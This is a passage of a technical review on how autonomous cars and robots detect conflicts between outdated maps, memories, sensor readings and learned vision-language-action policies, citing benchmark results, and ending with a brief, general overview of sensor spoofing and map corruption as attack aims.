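A network given only the map, with no information about the road, still scored 84% on artificial changes. It could only have been detecting signs of editing, such as an oddly placed crosswalk, and this was almost useless on real changes. The best version, trained with the map or the labels hidden at random, reached 73% on real changes.

The rarity of changes would be a problem even for a much better detector. Lambert and Hays estimate that at any given moment a car has a 0.0055% chance, or about 1 in 18,000, of being at a 30-metre square whose lanes or crosswalks have changed. Their best network caught 72% of the changed scenes and wrongly flagged 26% of the unchanged ones. If those rates held in everyday driving, the network would raise about 6,500 false alarms for every real change it found. They concluded that such a model was still far too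 inaccurate to use in a car.

The task was also easier than the real one. Lambert and Hays assumed that the car's position was known accurately, which rules out mislocalisation as an explanation. They excluded temporary changes such as construction zones, reasoning that the car should detect the cones and barriers as objects.

### Networks that correct the old map

Other networks take the old map as an input and output a corrected one. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) represent each lane or crosswalk on the old map by 30 points and the type of its markings. The network combines these with a bird's-eye view computed from camera images and outputs a map of the current road. It also labels each element as unchanged, inserted, deleted or altered, and can indicate whether an altered element's shape or markings changed. An engineer can use these labels to check what the network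 did to the map.

Training such a network requires pairs of old and new maps, which are scarce, so researchers had been making "old" maps by adding errors to correct ones. Wild and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which networks trained on artificial errors struggled with real changes. They therefore edited maps by hand to resemble real roadworks, where adding a lane usually also shifts the lane next to it and changes the road markings. They trained on these maps and tested on the real changes from *Trust, but Verify*, for which they drew the missing up-to-date maps.

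With hand-made edits, accuracy at detecting changes was 3.5 percentage points lower on real changes than on the edited maps. With scripted edits, it was 36 points lower. Despite the smaller drop with hand-made edits, the network's accuracy averaged only about 64% across the different kinds of real change, where guessing would again give 50%.

Wild and colleagues also found that the usual score for these networks, average precision, hides the problem. It measures how well the predicted map elements match the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. A network with no old map scored 39, and networks with one scored between 71 and 78, whichever kind of edit they had trained on. Yet some of these networks made only small corrections to lane shapes, while the one trained on hand-made edits could redraw a changed road. Most of an old map is still correct, so a network gets a good score by copying it.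 When Wild and colleagues scored only the changed elements and also required the network to name the type of change, average precision was about 10.

The problem is harder for a car that doesn't know its exact position, because when a lane line appears to have shifted, the car's position estimate may be wrong instead. *RTMap*, by Du, Yang and colleagues, uses one network to detect map changes and locate the car. The network starts from a rough GPS position and sorts map elements into three groups: those that match the camera images, those that are out of date, and those missing from the map. It then estimates the car's position from the matching elements only. Compared with using every element on the old map, this reduced the average sideways error from 16.3 cm to 12.5 cm and the lengthways error from 69 cm to 63 cm.

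The change detection itself was weak. In a test with added and removed crosswalks, RTMap flagged 49% of changed scenes and 34% of unchanged ones, for an average accuracy of 57%. (Du and colleagues' own run of the 2021 detector scored 54%, so these figures aren't comparable with the 73% that Lambert and Hays reported.)

RTMap also merges the results from many cars. In a small test on straight roads, the map's average precision was 46 after a second pass and 58 after a third, compared with 40 for the best single-pass method. Repeated passes could help with false alarms too. For the best network from 2021, an alarm is 2.8 times as likely at a changed place as at an unchanged one. Starting from odds of 1 in 18,000, about ten alarms in a row would make a real change more likely than not. This estimate assumes that errors on different passes are independent, which is wrong if every car's network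 misreads the same worn crosswalk.

### Monitoring whether a map is current

Integrity monitoring needs some independent check for errors that affect a whole map. Liu, Gao and Mohanty propose such a monitor, modelled on the alerts used in aviation, in *Language-Driven Semantic Change Detection in Urban Maps via Multi-Modal Deep Learning*. One part of the monitor outlines traffic lights, signs and buildings in camera images, and another labels the points in a 3D scan. Each part compares the current scene with the stored one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The monitor combines the two results in a weighted sum and triggers an alert when the sum is high.

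They tested the monitor on simulated streets from which they had removed objects. The camera part detected 95% of the changes in clear weather and 80% in fog and rain. For traffic signs alone, the rate fell from 82% to 49%. The test counted only frames in which at least 2% of the image had changed, and both images in each pair had the same viewpoint, lighting and weather. A real car would have to compare a foggy street with a map made on a clear day, and the fog would cause some of the difference.

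### Why repeated misses mislead

A robot that fetches objects faces the same question on a smaller scale. Suppose it remembers a red stool in a corner and is 90% sure that the stool is still there. Its detector misses the stool 30% of the time when it is present and correctly reports nothing 98% of the time when it is absent. After one miss, the probability that the stool is there is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 73\%$$

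If the robot looks five times, misses the stool each time and treats the misses as independent, the 0.3 becomes $0.3^5$ and the 0.98 becomes $0.98^5$. The probability that the stool is still there drops to about 2%, and most programs would delete it from the map.

But the misses may all have the same cause. Perhaps the detector can't recognise the stool from this angle, or light from a window washes it out. In the extreme case, every look from one spot gives the same result, so five misses provide no more evidence than one and the probability is still 73%.

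For a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose there is a 25% chance that the robot is standing at a blind spot, from which the detector always misses the stool. From anywhere else, the detector misses it at random 6.7% of the time, which keeps the overall miss rate at 30%.

| Evidence | Probability that the stool is there |
|---|---|
| Before looking | 90% |
| One miss | 73% |
| Five misses, treated as independent | 2% |
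| Five misses from one spot, allowing for blind spots | 71% |
| The same five misses, plus one from a new spot | 43% |

The four extra looks from the first spot lower the probability by two percentage points, and a single look from somewhere else lowers it by another 28. This assumes that a blind spot in one place doesn't change the chance of a blind spot in the next. If the detector has trouble with the stool itself, moving won't help much either.

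### A robot dog and a blue chair

In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a real robot, the four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. It had four fixed cameras and a memory of where it had seen particular objects. To check whether an object is in view, the robot sends its camera images to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It accepts a sighting only if the model reports high confidence, little ambiguity and direct visual evidence.

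They first measured how often the model misses things. The targets were a blue office chair, a red stool, an orange traffic cone and a person, each from 16 viewpoints. A human could see the target in 63 of the 256 images. The model missed it in 21 of those (33%) and never reported a target that wasn't there. The miss rate varied widely by target. The model missed the chair in 10 of 15 images, the stool in 10 of 16, the person in one and the cone in none. Even in clear views, it missed 29% of the targets.

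A broader request, such as "find the chair" instead of "find the blue office chair", recovered 11 of the 21 misses but also led the model to accept a different chair. A robot can therefore reduce its misses by searching with less specific descriptions, but this makes it more likely to fetch the wrong object.

In the next test, the robot walked away from each of eight viewpoints and came back six times, with the target in plain view on every visit. If the results had been independent, two successive visits would have agreed about half the time. They agreed in 36 of 40 cases. The robot missed the target on 87% of visits that followed a miss, compared with 6% of visits that followed a detection. At six of the eight viewpoints, all six visits gave the same result. Shrote and colleagues chose the viewpoints deliberately, so these figures don't describe rooms in general.

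They then removed the objects and repeated the visits. The model correctly reported nothing on all 48. But at all three viewpoints for the blue chair, it had also reported nothing on all six visits while the chair was there. Because the results were the same in both cases, no rule that uses only those results can determine whether the chair has gone. In the formula above, the miss rate from those viewpoints is close to 100% whether or not the chair is present, so a miss provides almost no information.

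Several rules failed in the expected way:

| Rule for rejecting a memory | Correct memories kept | Outdated memories rejected |
|---|---|---|
| After one to three misses | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| After six misses | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| After misses from clearly different viewpoints | 30 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Adapted Bayesian method, 90% prior | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Same method, 95% prior | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

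The viewpoint rule has larger totals because Shrote and colleagues scored it on 48 replayed sequences of observations. All 18 of its wrong rejections concerned the blue chair. Rewording the request corrected none of them. Showing the model an earlier picture of the chair and asking whether the same object was in view didn't help either, because the model's answer was always no, whether or not the chair was present.

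For the adapted Bayesian method in the last two rows, changing the starting assumption from 90% to 95% reversed the outcome, which suggests that the observations contributed very little. After six misses, another adapted method gave the chair a 2.9% chance of being there, whether it had gone or was in plain view.

Shrote and colleagues responded by changing the question. Their system doesn't estimate whether the object is still there. It decides only whether the memory is a good enough reason to walk to that place. Each memory has one of three states:

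| State | Groups of misses | May the robot go straight there? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified and active | 0 | Yes |
| Suspect | 1 | No |
| Dormant and untrusted | 2 or more | No |

The robot counts groups of misses, based on the viewpoint of each miss. A miss within 15 cm and 7.5° of an earlier one belongs to the same group and doesn't raise the count. A miss from at least 50 cm away, or from an angle at least 20° different, starts a new group. A miss that falls between these limits doesn't start one. Shrote and colleagues set these thresholds by hand, and a viewpoint that counts as new can still have the same blind spot as the old one.

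The system never deletes a memory, and one confirmed sighting makes an inactive memory active again. When the robot has no trusted memory of an object, it explores. The vision-language model ranks the edges of the explored area by how likely they are to lead to the object.

The final experiment compared this policy with one that discards its record of failed visits when a task ends. Shrote and colleagues removed the red stool and had the robot search for it once without success, which made the memory suspect. They then started the robot from three positions and asked it to find the stool. In all three trials, the policy that discards failed visits chose the old location, while the new policy chose somewhere unexplored.

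This is limited evidence. The three cases share one history, and each trial ended as soon as the robot had chosen a destination. In the experiments with long walks, an operator drove the robot to the destination by remote control. The result also follows almost directly from the rules, because a suspect memory can't be a destination. The experiment doesn't show that the robot finds things sooner. It might well take longer to find the blue chair, since the policy would send it away from a chair that is still there.

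In a separate trial, the stool was put back and the robot recognised it on the way to the remembered place. That trial started from a trusted memory, so it didn't test whether a dormant one can recover.

*HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that, when a check fails, turns on the spot to collect more views and checks again. If the second check also fails, the robot reports the failed candidate and can go exploring. Turning helps if the object has moved a little to one side, but it helps less with a blind spot because the robot still sees the remembered place from the same position.

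### Refusing updates that contradict the geometry

False sightings, like misses, cause errors in an object map. Large vision-language models can name almost anything, but they sometimes name things that aren't there, and their reported confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether an object is present. *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (Heckman, Biggie and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that checks each claim before it enters the map.

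The check compares the model's claim with a second source, called the geometric channel, which combines measured surfaces with labels from a fixed list of object classes. If the claim is that something is a pedestrian, the geometric channel may agree, contradict it (by labelling the same thing as a car, for instance) or provide no evidence either way. The program puts a contradicted claim in a queue instead of adding it to the map. If the two sources agree about that object within the next ten steps, the program marks the disagreement as resolved but still doesn't add the original claim.

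Claims that pass the check go through a second filter, which corrects for the model's overconfidence. Whenever the geometric channel can verify a claim, the program records whether the model was right. From this record it calculates a ratio $\Lambda$, which is how much more often the model reports this level of confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The map stores two running counts for each claim, $\alpha$ for and $\beta$ against, and updates them in proportion:

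$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \frac{1}{1+\Lambda}$$

The probability that the claim is true is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Both counts start at 1, so a first claim with $\Lambda = 5$ raises the probability from 50% to 61%. The program keeps a separate ratio for each class, because a model may be good at recognising cars and poor at recognising signs. If a single update would change the belief sharply, the program holds it back until more evidence arrives or a time limit passes. It also logs each change so that an engineer can undo it.

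Heckman and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives and indoor scans. The table shows the results for the drives, measured by overlap. Overlap is the number of objects correctly assigned to a class, divided by the number that either belong to the class or were assigned to it, so a perfect map scores 1.

| Class | Confidence correction only | With the check, true labels | With the check, labels from a real network |
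|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Traffic sign | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

With the check, 99.7% of the objects entered as cars really were cars, compared with 43.9% without it. But in that version the geometric channel used the dataset's own correct labels, and Heckman and colleagues scored the map against the same labels, so few errors were to be expected. The last column is the fairer test, because an ordinary image-labelling network supplied the labels. Precision was still 98.3% for cars but only 19% for pedestrians, so about four in five objects entered as pedestrians were something else.

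The method lets the geometric channel override the vision-language model, so the map loses a correct update when the channel is wrong and the model is right. In the version with a real labelling network, both sources interpret camera images, so glare or an unusual object could mislead both, and the check would find no contradiction. The experiments used exact camera positions, so they did not test localisation errors, which could make a robot attach correct claims to the wrong objects.

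The check also applies only to objects that the model reports. It doesn't cover the case in which a robot looks for a chair many times and never finds it, which Heckman and colleagues leave for future work. Every rule failed in that case in the experiments with Spot. A different kind of sensor might resolve it, because a depth camera can measure that something chair-sized is still in the remembered place without having to recognise it as a blue chair.

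## What do learned robot policies do when their inputs disagree?

The robot dog Spot had a list of remembered objects, so its program could check each entry against what the cameras detected. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such list, only habits learned from its training scenes. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and often proprioception, which measures the robot's own body, such as its joint angles and gripper position. These inputs can conflict with each other, or they can be consistent but conflict with the model's habits.

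### How a VLA model combines its inputs

At each decision, the model computes

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(v_t, s_t, l)$$

Here $v_t$ stands for the camera images, $s_t$ for the proprioceptive readings, $l$ for the instruction and $a_t$ for the next movements. The weights $\theta$ are fixed after training. The model converts its inputs into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent an image patch or a piece of text. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted mix of the others, and an action head turns the result into a short sequence of movements.

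*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways to give a model proprioceptive readings. π0.5 rounds each reading to a fixed set of levels and writes it into the text prompt. OpenVLA-OFT converts the readings into an extra token, and GR00T N1 sends them straight to the action head. Where the readings enter the model affects what a wrong one can do. Zhao and colleagues built a version of π0.5 in which the readings entered alongside the images. Switching the readings off redistributed about 17% of the instruction's attention among parts of the image. In that design, a wrong joint reading can probably change which parts of the image the model uses.

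None of these designs includes the steps that let a Kalman filter detect a conflict. An ordinary VLA model doesn't predict what its sensors should report, so it has no innovation to test, and it has no covariance for each input and no gate. If the images show the hand 5 cm to the left of where the joint sensors place it, the model still outputs only a movement, with no warning of the mismatch. Training doesn't encourage such a check, because it rewards only movements that match the demonstrator's, and the cameras and joint sensors agree in ordinary demonstrations. The network's activations may still contain traces of a conflict, which some run-time detectors try to read.

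Many VLA models generate each movement from random starting numbers. The spread of movements from different starts may be a poor substitute for a covariance, because the movements can be consistent but wrong, like the position estimate of an overconfident filter. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured something similar to this spread in a small VLA policy: how strongly the movement depends on the random numbers. This dependence grew in a version without images. It shrank slightly in a version without proprioception, although that version completed only 2% of a set of long tasks, compared with 85% for the full policy.

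One recent policy does predict its sensor readings. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *PredVLA*, describe a network with only 0.68 million trainable parameters that predicts image features and joint readings. The readings affect its movements only through the prediction errors. At each step, the program adjusts the network's internal state to reduce

$$E = \sum_t \left[\lambda_v\, \varepsilon_v(t) + \lambda_q\, \varepsilon_q(t) + C_t\right]$$

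over the last 40 steps. The terms $\varepsilon_v$ and $\varepsilon_q$ are the mean squared prediction errors for vision and proprioception, and $C_t$ penalises an internal state far from the one the network expected. PredVLA therefore has an innovation, but it has no gate, and both weights $\lambda$ are fixed at 1. As in ordinary least squares, a very wrong reading has more influence than a slightly wrong one.

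### How training can favour proprioception over vision

Engineers add proprioception to make movements more precise, but it can make a policy worse. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that policies using both vision and proprioception performed 15.8% worse than policies using vision alone. In their tests, the gripper always started from the same place while the target object was in a new random position each time, so only the images could show where the object was.

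Their explanation comes from the way training adjusts the weights. In a common design, separate networks turn the images and the arm readings into features $f_v$ and $f_s$, and the policy adds their contributions to predict a movement:

$$\hat{a} = \big(\psi_s(f_s) + \psi_v(f_v)\big)\, W + b$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{a}$ and the demonstrated movement $a$. For the weights $\omega_v$ of the vision network, the gradient is

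$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_v} = 2(\hat{a} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{a}}{\partial f_v} \cdot \frac{\partial f_v}{\partial \omega_v}$$

The first factor is the error remaining in the predicted movement, and both networks share it. If proprioception soon predicts the demonstrations well, this error shrinks and the vision network nearly stops learning, even if it cannot yet locate the object. Proprioception is easier to learn from because it consists of a few clean numbers. For example, when the gripper closes, one reading goes from 1 to 0, while the image changes by only a few pixels.

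In a simplified example, a policy computes a grasping movement by adding a weighted proprioceptive feature and a weighted visual feature. During the grasp, the proprioceptive feature is 1, the visual feature is 0.1, and the demonstrated movement is 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them in proportion to the features, to about 0.99 for proprioception and 0.099 for vision. Vision then contributes 0.099 × 0.1, or about 1% of the movement. If the object is missing and the visual feature drops to zero, the policy still makes about 99% of the grasping movement.

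To find out when this matters, Lu and colleagues ran a vision-only policy on a simulated assembly task and let the combined policy take over for ten time steps. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily. It noticeably reduced success when the arm had to change its motion, which is when visual input is most important, for example to locate the base of the assembly.

The remedy estimates the probability $\rho$ that each moment of a demonstration is such a transition, then multiplies the proprioceptive network's learning step by a factor proportional to $1-\rho$. This leaves more of the error for the vision network to learn from. Policies that combined vision and proprioception did better than vision-only ones when trained this way, so the problem was how the policy had learned to use proprioception rather than proprioception itself.

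A policy can also favor vision and language over proprioception. Zhao and colleagues point out that the vision and language parts of a VLA model learn from huge datasets before robot training begins, while the proprioceptive part starts from scratch. Which input dominates therefore has to be measured for each model.

### False reports of the hand's position

Most such measurements use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm. It has four groups of ten tasks: Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the target object, Goal varies the goal, and Long has tasks with more steps.

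*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept these tasks the same and changed the robot's hardware and setup in eleven ways. One test added random noise to the hand position and angle reported to the policy, while the arm's controller still received the true values. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 5 cm in each direction and 8° in angle.

At that level, π0.5 succeeded about as often as before, and its first movement changed by no more than it does between two runs with identical inputs. X-VLA, which outputs absolute hand positions rather than small steps from the current position, had a success rate about 20 percentage points below its normal 98%. Two other models, NORA and MolmoAct, scored exactly the same as without noise because they never receive the hand position, so their results don't show how they would handle a conflict.

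The noise was also easier to cope with than most real faults. It was random at every step, so its errors partly cancel, and the average of 20 independent readings would be off by only about 1.1 cm in each direction. A badly calibrated joint sensor gives the same error every time. It also feeds that error to the arm's controller, which the test shielded from the noise. In a follow-up with OpenVLA-OFT, noise of 2 cm in the report to the policy left success at 96%, but the same noise in the controller's estimate cut it to 47%. The good result for π0.5 therefore shows that the policy can do without an accurate report of the hand's position, but not that a robot running it could tolerate a faulty joint sensor.

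Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar ranking by a different method in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*. At each step they ran the model three times: with all its inputs, with the images replaced by zeros, and with the proprioception replaced by zeros. They measured how much each replacement changed the movement. In LIBERO, images accounted for 29.6% of the combined change for X-VLA, whereas π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT depended mainly on images.

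This balance can vary between benchmarks and during a task. The images' share for X-VLA rose to 50% in CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, and to about 93% in simulations of a Google robot. An X-VLA model that is sensitive to false hand positions in LIBERO might therefore hardly react to them on the simulated Google robot. For π0.5, the balance also changed during a task, around the moments when the gripper closed or opened.

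Replacing an input with zeros measures its influence, but creates an unusual kind of conflict. A black image is unlike anything in the training data. Zeros in place of joint readings may be within the normal range, because many models rescale their inputs so that zero is the average reading. The test may then compare the effect of a missing image with that of a plausible but false arm position.

Zhang and colleagues also used the measurement to correct movements. When the images had less influence than usual, their program pushed the movement slightly further in the direction the images favoured. On a real two-armed robot, this raised average success from 56.5% to 75.3%, which suggests that the original policy relied too little on vision. But the correction doesn't check whether the images are right, so with a faulty camera it would strengthen the wrong input.

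### When the policy's commands have the wrong effect

A steady fault in LIBERO-RIG is closer to a real conflict than random noise is. The experimenters rotated every commanded movement by a fixed angle, as if the camera and arm were miscalibrated. At 25°, a command to move 20 cm forward takes the hand about 8 cm off course. The first image looks normal, but once the arm moves, both the camera and the reported hand position show that the hand isn't going where the policy sent it.

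When experimenters rotated the robot's hand motion commands by 25°, average success across eight vision-language-action (VLA) models fell from 93% to 28%. Most of the models didn't compensate for the rotation. The tasks were still possible, since recorded demonstrations worked about as well as usual when the experimenters rotated the commands back by the same angle. A Kalman filter that predicted the hand's position from the command would produce a large innovation, the difference between the measured and predicted positions, almost at once.

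X-VLA was barely affected, averaging 97% success across all the angles tested. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because it commands absolute positions. If the hand ends up to one side of the goal, the next command still sends it to the same goal, so the error shrinks. The policy corrects the error without detecting the conflict that caused it. However, such a policy has to know where the hand is, and false reports of the hand's position reduced X-VLA's success more than any other model's.

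### Readings from another episode

Sawada and Kasahara tested PredVLA by making its vision and proprioception disagree. They replaced some of one input's readings in the policy's 40-step window with real readings from an unrelated episode and left the other input unchanged. Each false reading was therefore plausible on its own.

Replacing half of the images changed success by less than five points in each of the three groups of short tasks. Replacing only a quarter of the joint readings lowered success by 49.7 points on Object tasks, 5.7 on Spatial tasks and 4.4 on Goal tasks.

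The loss on Object tasks was much larger than the loss from having no proprioception. When the program ignored the proprioceptive error, success fell by 14.2 points, and when it ignored both inputs, success fell by 12.2. A gate that detected and discarded the false joint readings would therefore have avoided most of the loss. Similarly, the language models on the simulated ice fell into more holes with an outdated memory than with none.

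The small effect of the false images offers limited reassurance, because the true images also had little influence on PredVLA. Ignoring them lowered its performance by only three to five points. PredVLA is also far smaller than an ordinary VLA model and works differently, so its results may not apply to models such as π0.5.

The table compares the three policies. The camera figures for π0.5 and X-VLA come from another LIBERO-RIG test, in which the experimenters moved the scene camera 5° to 50° around the workspace. Each figure is an average over all the angles.

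| Policy | Change to arm readings | Success | Change to images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Random noise, 5 cm and 8° | Almost unchanged | Camera moved | 97% to 74% |
| X-VLA | Random noise, 5 cm and 8° | Down 20 points | Camera moved | 98% to 30% |
| PredVLA, Object tasks | A quarter from another episode | Down 50 points | Half from another episode | Changed by under 5 points |

X-VLA relies mostly on proprioception in LIBERO, yet moving the camera hurt it more than it hurt π0.5. A policy can rely little on an input overall and still fail when that input changes, perhaps because it needs the input at a few critical moments. The most damaging false input differs between models, which matters for both sensor spoofing and accidental faults.

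### Removing an input

Chen and colleagues compared their full policy with versions that lacked one input. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed in 500 attempts per group.

| Task group | All inputs | No image | No wrist camera | No proprioception | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.4 | 82.2 | 92.2 | 33.8 | 82.0 |
| Object | 99.6 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 18.2 | 97.2 |
| Goal | 96.8 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 44.0 | 8.8 |
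| Long | 85.2 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 2.0 | 55.2 |

The version without images still completed 96% of the Object tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that proprioception and the task context are enough to solve these tasks because only the target object changes while the layout stays the same.

Removing proprioception did far more harm, although the policy did not lack information. On recorded demonstrations, the version without proprioception predicted the hand's movements about as accurately as the full policy, probably because the images show where the arm is. It failed when it had to act on the results of its own movements. The experimenters restarted 18 failed attempts at Object tasks from just before the grasp. The full policy succeeded in 94% of these restarts, compared with 6% for the version without proprioception. Testing only on recorded data would not have revealed this difference.

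These results seem to contradict the finding that OpenVLA-OFT works with useless reports of the hand's position. When Cui and colleagues fully corrupted the report in one follow-up on the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed at 97%. But the two policies differ in size and training, so one may depend on proprioception where the other has learned to find the arm in the images. Zhao and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 trained with and without proprioception on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Including the current readings added between 1.1 and 3.1 points to an average success rate of 54.6%, and only the largest gain was statistically clear.

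The harder tasks, which combined two or three steps, showed a larger effect. Success was 28% without proprioception and 39% when the action head received the last eight readings. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 31%, so the policy was using the changes over time. The readings included the mobile base's position in the room, so a policy that uses them could pick up a localisation error, although the experiment didn't test this.

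Removing an input shows how much a policy needs it, but not how the policy handles a conflict, because a missing input can't contradict the others. To test that, an experimenter has to supply a false input and record whether the robot follows it or the accurate ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of a conflict in which a policy carried on to the end of a task because its arm had made the right movements, even though the images showed that the task had failed.

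### Objects away from their training positions

In the input tests, the objects were usually where the policy had learned they would be. Moving them creates a different conflict. The sensors are all accurate and agree with each other, but their readings contradict what the policy learned, just as they would contradict an outdated map.

The clearest evidence comes from tests that record where the robot's hand goes. When objects were swapped or a bottle was missing, the hand mostly went to the old position. The bottle test is from LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO designed to expose memorised solutions. A lower success rate alone would be weaker evidence, because a policy may also fail if it sees the object in its new place but can't plan a suitable grasp.

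PredVLA shows that a policy can complete many tasks with memorised movements when nothing has moved. With its error correction switched off, its movements depend only on the instruction and the trained weights, not on sensor readings. It still completed 74% of the Spatial tasks, 79% of the Goal tasks and 78% of the Object tasks, but only 28% of the Long ones. A high score on the standard short tasks is therefore poor evidence that a policy would detect a moved object. A policy can use memorised movements, just as a robot can use an accurate floor plan, but it also needs to detect when they no longer fit.

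LIBERO-RIG changes the distance between the robot and objects by moving the robot's base. If the base turns by 10°, an object half a metre away shifts by about 9 cm relative to the robot, so a memorised reach will miss it. OpenVLA-OFT maintained a success rate of at least 80% for shifts up to 2 cm and 5°, π0.5 up to 5 cm and 10°, and X-VLA up to 10 cm and 15°.

The ranking changed when the experimenters raised or lowered the table with the objects on it. π0.5 stayed above 80% up to 7 cm, but X-VLA did so only up to 2 cm. X-VLA may have learned the table's height as a constant because the height never changed in the standard tasks. Both tests also change the images, however, so failures could come from either a memorised position or difficulty with an unfamiliar view.

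Training on more varied camera views helped one policy handle a moved camera, but helped little with other kinds of conflict. LIBERO-Plus, another variant of the benchmark, changes what the cameras see, and its developers used such changes to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further. Cui and colleagues found that this version succeeded 79% of the time with a moved scene camera, compared with 59% for the original. With a moved base, it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 59%, and with rotated commands it did no better than the original.

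### When the instruction contradicts the scene

An instruction is also a prior, because it reflects what a person believed about the world before the robot looked. "Pick up the plate on the table in the kitchen" implies there is a plate on that table. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) cites a psychological study in which people misremembered an object's location in about one in seven attempts.

Some policies may not respond to a wrong instruction because they hardly use instructions. In Chen and colleagues' removal test, the version without an instruction completed 97% of the Object tasks, since the scene was enough to identify the task. It completed only 8.8% of the Goal tasks, which all share the same scene. That is about what it would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. The test removed the instruction rather than replacing it with a wrong one, but a policy that can infer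 the task from the scene would probably do the usual task even if the instruction named an absent object.

Even a VLA model that uses the instruction has no good way to refuse it. Its output is a movement, which can't convey that there is no plate, so the best it can do is keep the robot still. A vision-language model used as a planner writes its plan in words, so its output can include an objection or a question.

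Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested how often such planners do so. They used 1,250 images from five robotics datasets to generate 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. A vision-language model listed the objects in each image and their properties, fixed rules identified requests that wouldn't work, and templates turned those requests into sentences.

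The instructions fall into eight categories, three of which involve conflicts with the scene. The named object, such as a rubber duck, may be missing. The request may assume something false, as "Turn off the monitor" does when the monitor is already off. The request may also be physically impossible in the scene, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The other five cover ambiguous objects, vague requests, personal preferences, abilities the robot lacks and instructions that contradict themselves.

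The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. These percentages cover all eight categories, so they don't give the rate for conflicts with the scene alone. Newer models may do better.

The best prompting method greatly increased the abstention rate, to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The robotics model could evidently recognise most of the problems but didn't act on them by default. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The score therefore measures missed detections but not false alarms. The correct answers also depend on the first model's description of the image, so if it overlooked a rubber duck, the benchmark would count a sensible plan to fetch the duck as a failure.

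VLN-NF tests both kinds of error. The robot has to reach a particular room, search it, and either identify the requested object or report NOT-FOUND. The benchmark uses scans of real buildings and pairs each existing instruction with an impossible version. A language model wrote the impossible version by replacing the object with a plausible alternative that wasn't in the room, and a detector searched every view of the room to confirm that it was absent. In a manual check of 5% of the pairs, fewer than 2% had errors. The validation set from unfamiliar buildings has 718 pairs.

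The main score, called REV-SPL, is the average over all attempts of the product

$$R \cdot D \cdot C \cdot \frac{\min(p, \ell)}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

$R$ is 1 if the robot reaches the room and 0 if not, and $D$ is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. $C$ is the fraction of the room's objects that came into view, $p$ is the length of the robot's search and $\ell$ is the length of a reference search. For example, a robot that sees 80% of the objects, searches for twice the reference length and answers correctly scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A lucky guess after little searching scores low. If the robot correctly reports NOT-FOUND after seeing 20% of the objects and searching for a tenth of the reference length, it scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

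All the systems scored poorly on a scale from 0 to 100. Two agents based on language models scored 1.0 and 1.5, and a navigation network trained on example routes scored 4.2. ROAM, which Su and colleagues designed for the task, scored 6.1. ROAM uses a trained network to reach the room, then a language model and a vision-language model to search it. Because the score multiplies several factors, a low score can mean that the robot never found the room, searched too little or gave the wrong answer.

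Simply adding NOT-FOUND to the trained network's options made it end searches too early. Su and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which show many reasonable ways to search a room but contain no clear sign that a search is complete.

A robot can search a whole room and still wrongly report NOT-FOUND if it fails to recognise the object. Spot's vision-language model, for example, repeatedly missed a blue chair in plain view. The score counts an object as seen once it is visible from the robot's position, even if the robot doesn't recognise it.

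## How can an attacker create or hide a conflict?

An attacker can study the checks a robot runs and choose false readings that pass them, whereas a worn sensor or a closed door produces the same readings whatever the checks are. The usual method is spoofing, or feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine. An attacker can also place a misleading object near the robot or alter its stored map.

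### Three aims

| Aim | Example in an office corridor | Effect on the robot's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a conflict | A false obstruction appears in an open doorway | An alarm, although nothing has changed |
| Hide a conflict | A person in the doorway disappears from the lidar scan | No alarm, although the way is blocked |
| Corrupt the map | Someone edits the map so that a wall is 1 m out of place | Alarms about sensors that are working |

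An attacker can use an invented conflict to stop the robot, or to make it drop a good sensor that disagrees with one giving false readings. Stricter thresholds for detecting conflicts make them harder to hide, but also make it easier for an attacker to get a good sensor rejected.

### A slow drift that passes the gate

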